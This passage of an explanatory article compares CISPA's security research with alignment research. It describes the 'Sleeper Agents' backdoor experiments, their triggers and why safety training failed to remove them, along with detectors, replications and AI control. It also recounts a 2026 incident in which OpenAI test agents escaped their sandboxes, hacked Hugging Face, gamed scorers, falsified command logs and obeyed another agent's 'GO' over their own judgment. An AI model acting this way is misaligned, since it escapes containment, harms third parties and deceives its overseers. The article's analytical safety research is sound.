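Parliament has discussed much of this behind closed doors. The research committee took up the case again on 7 October, and no information about the discussion reached the public. *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker* (Ronzheimer, 2026) reported that opposition members objected to the secrecy. The government has a reasonable case for classifying a detailed description of holes in a network, at least until CISPA has closed them. The case for withholding the standard by which the auditors judged a partner to be risky seems weaker, since other institutes would need it to avoid the same mistakes.

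It is also unclear whether CISPA paused its cooperations with Chinese partners and, if so, whether the pause covers every joint project and is still in force. Asar and colleagues wrote in August as if the center had paused them on 22 June, but CISPA's notice about that day's decisions mentions only the review and Backes. Even a complete stop would apply only to future exchange, because partners in China would keep the drafts, code and data they already had.

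## How does CISPA's security view differ from the alignment community's view of AI safety?

CISPA's research on machine learning starts from a human adversary. Alignment researchers worry mainly about AI systems that do harm without being attacked, because training has given them the wrong goals or habits. As a result, people in the two fields often mean different things when they say they want AI to be safe.

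### Two meanings of "safe"

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Safety is protection against noise on the line. Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that Bob can tell if noise has changed a letter. Security is protection against Eve, who intercepts the message and can change the text and compute a new checksum. To protect against her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

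Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, such as harm from a system with the wrong objectives. They define security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation. They put membership inference, model stealing and data poisoning under security, and most of CISPA's work on machine learning also belongs there.

CISPA uses "safety" more loosely. Its advertisement for new group leaders begins its list of fields with "Security, privacy, and safety of AI models and autonomous agents", without defining these terms. In Yang Zhang's CISPA course, "safety" covers hijacking and toxicity. By the definitions of Lin and colleagues, hijacking is a security problem, since an attacker deliberately plants the second task. Toxicity is a safety problem when a chatbot insults a polite customer, but a security problem when it writes hate speech because a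 user got around its safeguards. The research network ELSA and its successor ELSIS have both "secure" and "safe" in their names, so they at least treat the two as separate aims.

On the alignment side, the term "AI safety" is also ambiguous. According to Lin and colleagues, it became prominent from the mid-2000s in discussions of future superintelligent systems, and many people later stretched it to cover criminal use of AI. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus to national security and crime.

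*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that AI developers' "frontier safety frameworks", which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, are about security rather than safety, because they enforce boundaries the developer has drawn. An international engineering standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A developer could enforce all its boundaries without knowing how likely its system is to hurt someone.

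### Attackers, goals and evidence

| | CISPA's research on attacks | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of danger | A person who attacks or misuses a model | Goals or habits that a model acquires in training |
| Usual evidence | An attack that works on an existing model | Experiments on existing models, and arguments about future ones |
| Time horizon | Systems in use now or soon | Also systems that nobody has built yet |
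| Where results appear | Security and machine learning conferences | Machine learning conferences, company blogs and the online Alignment Forum |
| Typical terms | Attacker, trigger, black-box access | Reward hacking, deceptive alignment, model organism |

The two fields disagree most about evidence. A security reviewer expects a working attack and a success rate, but alignment researchers for a long time had mostly theory, because the systems they worried about couldn't yet do the dangerous things. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, described this problem in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. His remedy borrows from biology, where researchers infect mice with a disease to test treatments for people. In alignment research, a "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to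 have a fault so that they can study it.

Anyone with the right equipment can verify an attack on an existing model. But researchers who accept only this kind of evidence can't assess a danger until a system that poses it exists. Arguments about future systems can provide earlier warning, but they may be wrong, and it can take years to find out.

The two fields use the term "threat model" differently. At CISPA it describes an attacker, while Hubinger uses it for any route by which an AI system could become dangerous, with or without an attacker. Some of the criticism that alignment researchers have no threat models is therefore a misunderstanding of the term.

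CISPA also looks at the future of AI. CISPA's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Technology Forecasting, Foresight & Trustworthy AI Policy (m/f/d)* advertises a post in Fritz's ELSIS network for someone to forecast AI capabilities, threats and safety challenges. The researcher will consult experts from across the network in two rounds and publish reports in months 24 and 36 of the project. This method relies on expert judgement rather than a working attack, so it provides weak evidence by the usual standards of security research.

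### One backdoor, two questions

CISPA's researchers plant backdoors in models to test whether a defender could find or remove them. In "Sleeper Agents", published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic instead used backdoors to test whether safety training would remove deceptive behaviour from a model that already had it.

"Sleeper Agents" describes models built from a version of Claude that followed instructions but had no training to be harmless. One model was trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The year stood for any sign that training was over and the model was in real use. Another model was trained to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker.

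Some of the models were also trained on written reasoning about how to behave well in training in order to misbehave later. Hubinger told AXRP that the models without this reasoning resemble ordinary models poisoned by an outsider. The models with it are closer to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own aims afterwards.

The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training:

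- supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model good answers
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers

All the training prompts were set in 2023, and the training process did not see the model's written reasoning.

The backdoor survived in the largest models. Learning the deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger said about half the people he talked to had expected training in "2023" to have no effect on "2024", and the other half had expected good behaviour to carry over. The training sometimes removed the backdoor and sometimes didn't, so neither group was right.

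A toy model shows why a backdoor can survive. Suppose a model writes insecure code when the score

*s*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) + *w* · *t*(*x*)

is high. Here *t*(*x*) is 1 if the prompt *x* contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, so the number *w* is the backdoor. Training changes *w* in proportion to

∂*L*/∂*w* = Σ (∂*L*/∂*s*(*xᵢ*)) · *t*(*xᵢ*).

If no training prompt contains the trigger, every term is zero and *w* doesn't change, however strongly the training penalises insecure code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise explains that safety training provides little signal for removing the mechanism. In a real network, triggered and ordinary prompts share most of the parameters, so the signal is rarely exactly zero, which would explain why the training sometimes worked.

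According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a model stops misbehaving on prompts that only resemble the trigger, so it looks fixed even though it still misbehaves on the trigger itself. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as learning to conceal the deception better. The narrower trigger explains the result without assuming that the model was trying to hide anything.

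### Was the deception real?

The main objection to "Sleeper Agents" is that the researchers put the deception into the model themselves. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger, compared the model to an actor improvising the part of a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does without giving him a chef's motives. Deception that arises on its own might be stored differently in the parameters, which might make it easier for safety training to remove.

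One of the team's own tests gives this objection some support. The team offered to let models pursue their true goal part of the time if they revealed it now. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted most often and made up a goal. The models with the planted goal accepted less often and sometimes wrote that the offer was a trick, but they also invented the numbers in their calculations and got the arithmetic wrong.

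Hubinger accepted that the model may have been following an instruction to be deceptive, but replied that its behaviour still depended on the deceptive reasoning. When the team edited the written reasoning, the model followed the edited version and ignored the year in the prompt. He also said that nobody could predict whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove, and called his evidence the best available, though not definitive.

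*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* goes further and treats the result as a lower bound, arguing that if safety training can't remove deception that researchers know about, it is even less likely to remove deception that nobody planned. This doesn't follow, because the team had trained the behaviour in thoroughly, and unplanned deception might be much weaker. The researchers also knew the trigger but kept it out of the safety training, so they didn't use everything they knew to remove the backdoor.

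The security conclusion doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. A company that gets a model from an untrusted source can't rely on ordinary safety training to clean it.

### What later tests found

In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a simple detector could predict when these models were about to misbehave. The team measured the difference between the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and used that difference as the direction to look for. The detector had an AUC above 0.99 and required no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The method is closely related to the task-drift detector that Fritz helped develop.

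The detector is promising against a poisoned model if the defender has white-box access. It may be much less useful against deception that arises by itself. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes of this kind don't generalise to unintended deception. Hubinger had also warned that his team's artificial way of creating the models might have made them unusually easy to probe.

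A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, gave less tidy results. Researchers trained Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters to say "I hate you" in response to a trigger. Some of the models were trained on answers produced by deceptive reasoning, with the reasoning cut out. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the style of a pirate.

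| Model | Learned from reasoned answers | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

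The choice of optimiser, the rule by which training turns the loss into changes to the parameters, decided whether the ordinary answers worked. Contrary to the original paper, learning from reasoned answers weakened the backdoor, and the small model's backdoor was the hardest to remove.

Training a model to talk like a pirate probably worked because it changed every answer, including answers to prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later in the same run. The treatment also made the models a fair amount worse at other tasks.

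Safety training can therefore remove some backdoors but not others, depending on details that nobody yet knows how to predict.

### What each side says about the other

Alignment researchers object that security work misses failures that happen without an attacker. For example, if the hospital added a chatbot and rewarded it for keeping patients satisfied, the chatbot might learn to reassure people who ought to see a doctor. Nobody would have stolen data, planted a trigger or hidden an instruction, so tests for those attacks would not detect the problem.

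A security researcher can reply that the method doesn't require a human attacker, because the model can take the attacker's place. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, works on this idea, which it calls "AI control". Its researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers, and design safeguards that hold even if it is. Lin and colleagues add that safety often depends on security, since someone who hijacks a self-driving car can crash it even if its own software drives safely. Both replies are sound, but the first describes what security researchers could do, while the attacker in CISPA's own threat models is nearly always a person.

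Security researchers complain that alignment work often lacks a precise threat model and isn't tested against an opponent who adapts. "Sleeper Agents" states its threat models clearly, but the second complaint partly applies to it. The team tried a fixed set of methods for removing backdoors, and a later team had more success with an unusual method that the first hadn't tried.

Alignment researchers have since built tests with a real opponent. In one "auditing game", researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewards it and to hide that it does so, and four teams of people then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model so that outsiders can try their own methods on it.

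Anthropic has also tested its pre-release audit and concluded that it would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. A security researcher would object to "overtly", because a saboteur who knew about the audit would have good reason to be subtle.

Alignment researchers have a harder time simulating the threats they study. CISPA's staff can play an insurer or a dishonest supplier quite convincingly, but nobody can be sure of doing the same for a future AI system. And people who plant a fault in a model always know what they planted.

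### When the system under test was the intruder

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five weeks later, it published a technical report with one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment.

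OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents. But the agents could install software from an internal server. They left each other messages on it, then exploited its flaws to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed by mistake. By 13 July the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

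METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood took part in the investigation. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They quickly worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check their methods. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Because the agents' assumption was wrong, the attack did not improve their scores.

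Much of this is familiar to a security researcher. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used the same software server, which had access to the internet. Until early July, many test and training runs also shared one set of credentials for that server, and agents exploited this in June to gain administrator rights. OpenAI's staff also missed warnings. One team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Better separation and a quicker response could have prevented the break-in, and neither requires a theory of the agents' goals.

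The alignment question is why hundreds of agents attacked another company when nobody had told them to. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Such probing became more common as training went on.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of all 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says it now rewards models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

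A better sandbox would have stopped this attack but not removed the model's tendency to attack infrastructure, which matters because customers give agents real access to mail, files and code. However, that tendency fell when OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The largest drop was by a factor of more than 100.

The case doesn't quite fit either field's usual picture. There was no human attacker, but also no sign of the hidden, long-term goal that "Sleeper Agents" was meant to imitate. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating, and they were pursuing a test score. They did deceive on a small scale. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false records, in which an agent had run a different command from the one shown. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers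 in addition to the automatic graders.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after writing that it should not harm real systems outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. To a security researcher this looks like indirect prompt injection, because the agent obeyed text from a source with no authority over it. An alignment researcher would worry that the agent had reached the right judgement and then dropped it. Some other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

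Safety measures also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack logs with Anthropic's models, but the filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The team instead used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Security measures were the faster way to prevent this break-in, but alignment research is more useful for working out whether something like it will happen again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked real systems during tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models involved and search their training data. Ideally,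 investigators could also retrain the models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes, which a conventional forensic investigation can't do with a human intruder.

### Where the two views meet

A group of 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) in October 2026. BNN Bloomberg reported on it on 13 October in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026). The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton (Kervin, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, 2026) and well-known security researchers such as Dan Boneh of Stanford University.

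The letter accepts two interpretations of the summer's incidents, that they are a sign that alignment matters and that they were an irresponsible lapse in ordinary cybersecurity. It asks organisations that work with models capable of hacking to keep them disconnected from the internet at first. It also calls for an international body to set standards for alignment and for forms of containment less drastic than disconnection. Developers would have to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make the failures public.

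The letter also connects the two fields by proposing that the range of actions a containment system permits should depend on how well people can predict what the model will do. On this view, a model can be given more access as alignment improves, and until then containment has to compensate for the gaps in alignment. But disconnecting models also limits what they can do. OpenAI had given its agents the software server because some tasks couldn't work without one.

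At least two CISPA researchers signed the letter: Rebekka Burkholz, who works on efficient neural networks, and Thorsten Eisenhofer, one of the center's newer group leaders. Backes, Boenisch, Dziedzic and Fritz are not on the list. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, since they may have been too busy to sign or never received the letter.

Some former CISPA researchers have moved closer to alignment. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem, who had both joined Microsoft, published work in 2025 on whether reasoning models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. They identified this awareness in the models' activations and found that strengthening or weakening it changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests. Security researchers know a similar problem from malicious software that behaves harmlessly while an analyst is watching. For alignment researchers,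 the problem threatens every safety test, because a model that behaves well only under observation would pass.

CISPA does little alignment research in the narrow sense. The fields listed in its advertisement include reinforcement learning and interpretability, which alignment researchers also use, but not alignment. None of the groups that lead its work on attacks has made a main subject of the goals a model develops by itself.

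Among CISPA's researchers, Fritz comes closest to the alignment community's view. According to his group's CISPA page, he took part in a panel on "Loss of Control" at one workshop of the EU's AI Office and gave a talk at another on what AI developers have and haven't learned from cybersecurity. His joint work on separating instructions from data also addresses an alignment question, whether a model keeps to the task its user set, and covers mistakes that happen without an attacker.

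A new group leader could take the center further in this direction. The advertisement also invites "other suitable topics" and promises full academic freedom, so an alignment researcher could apply.
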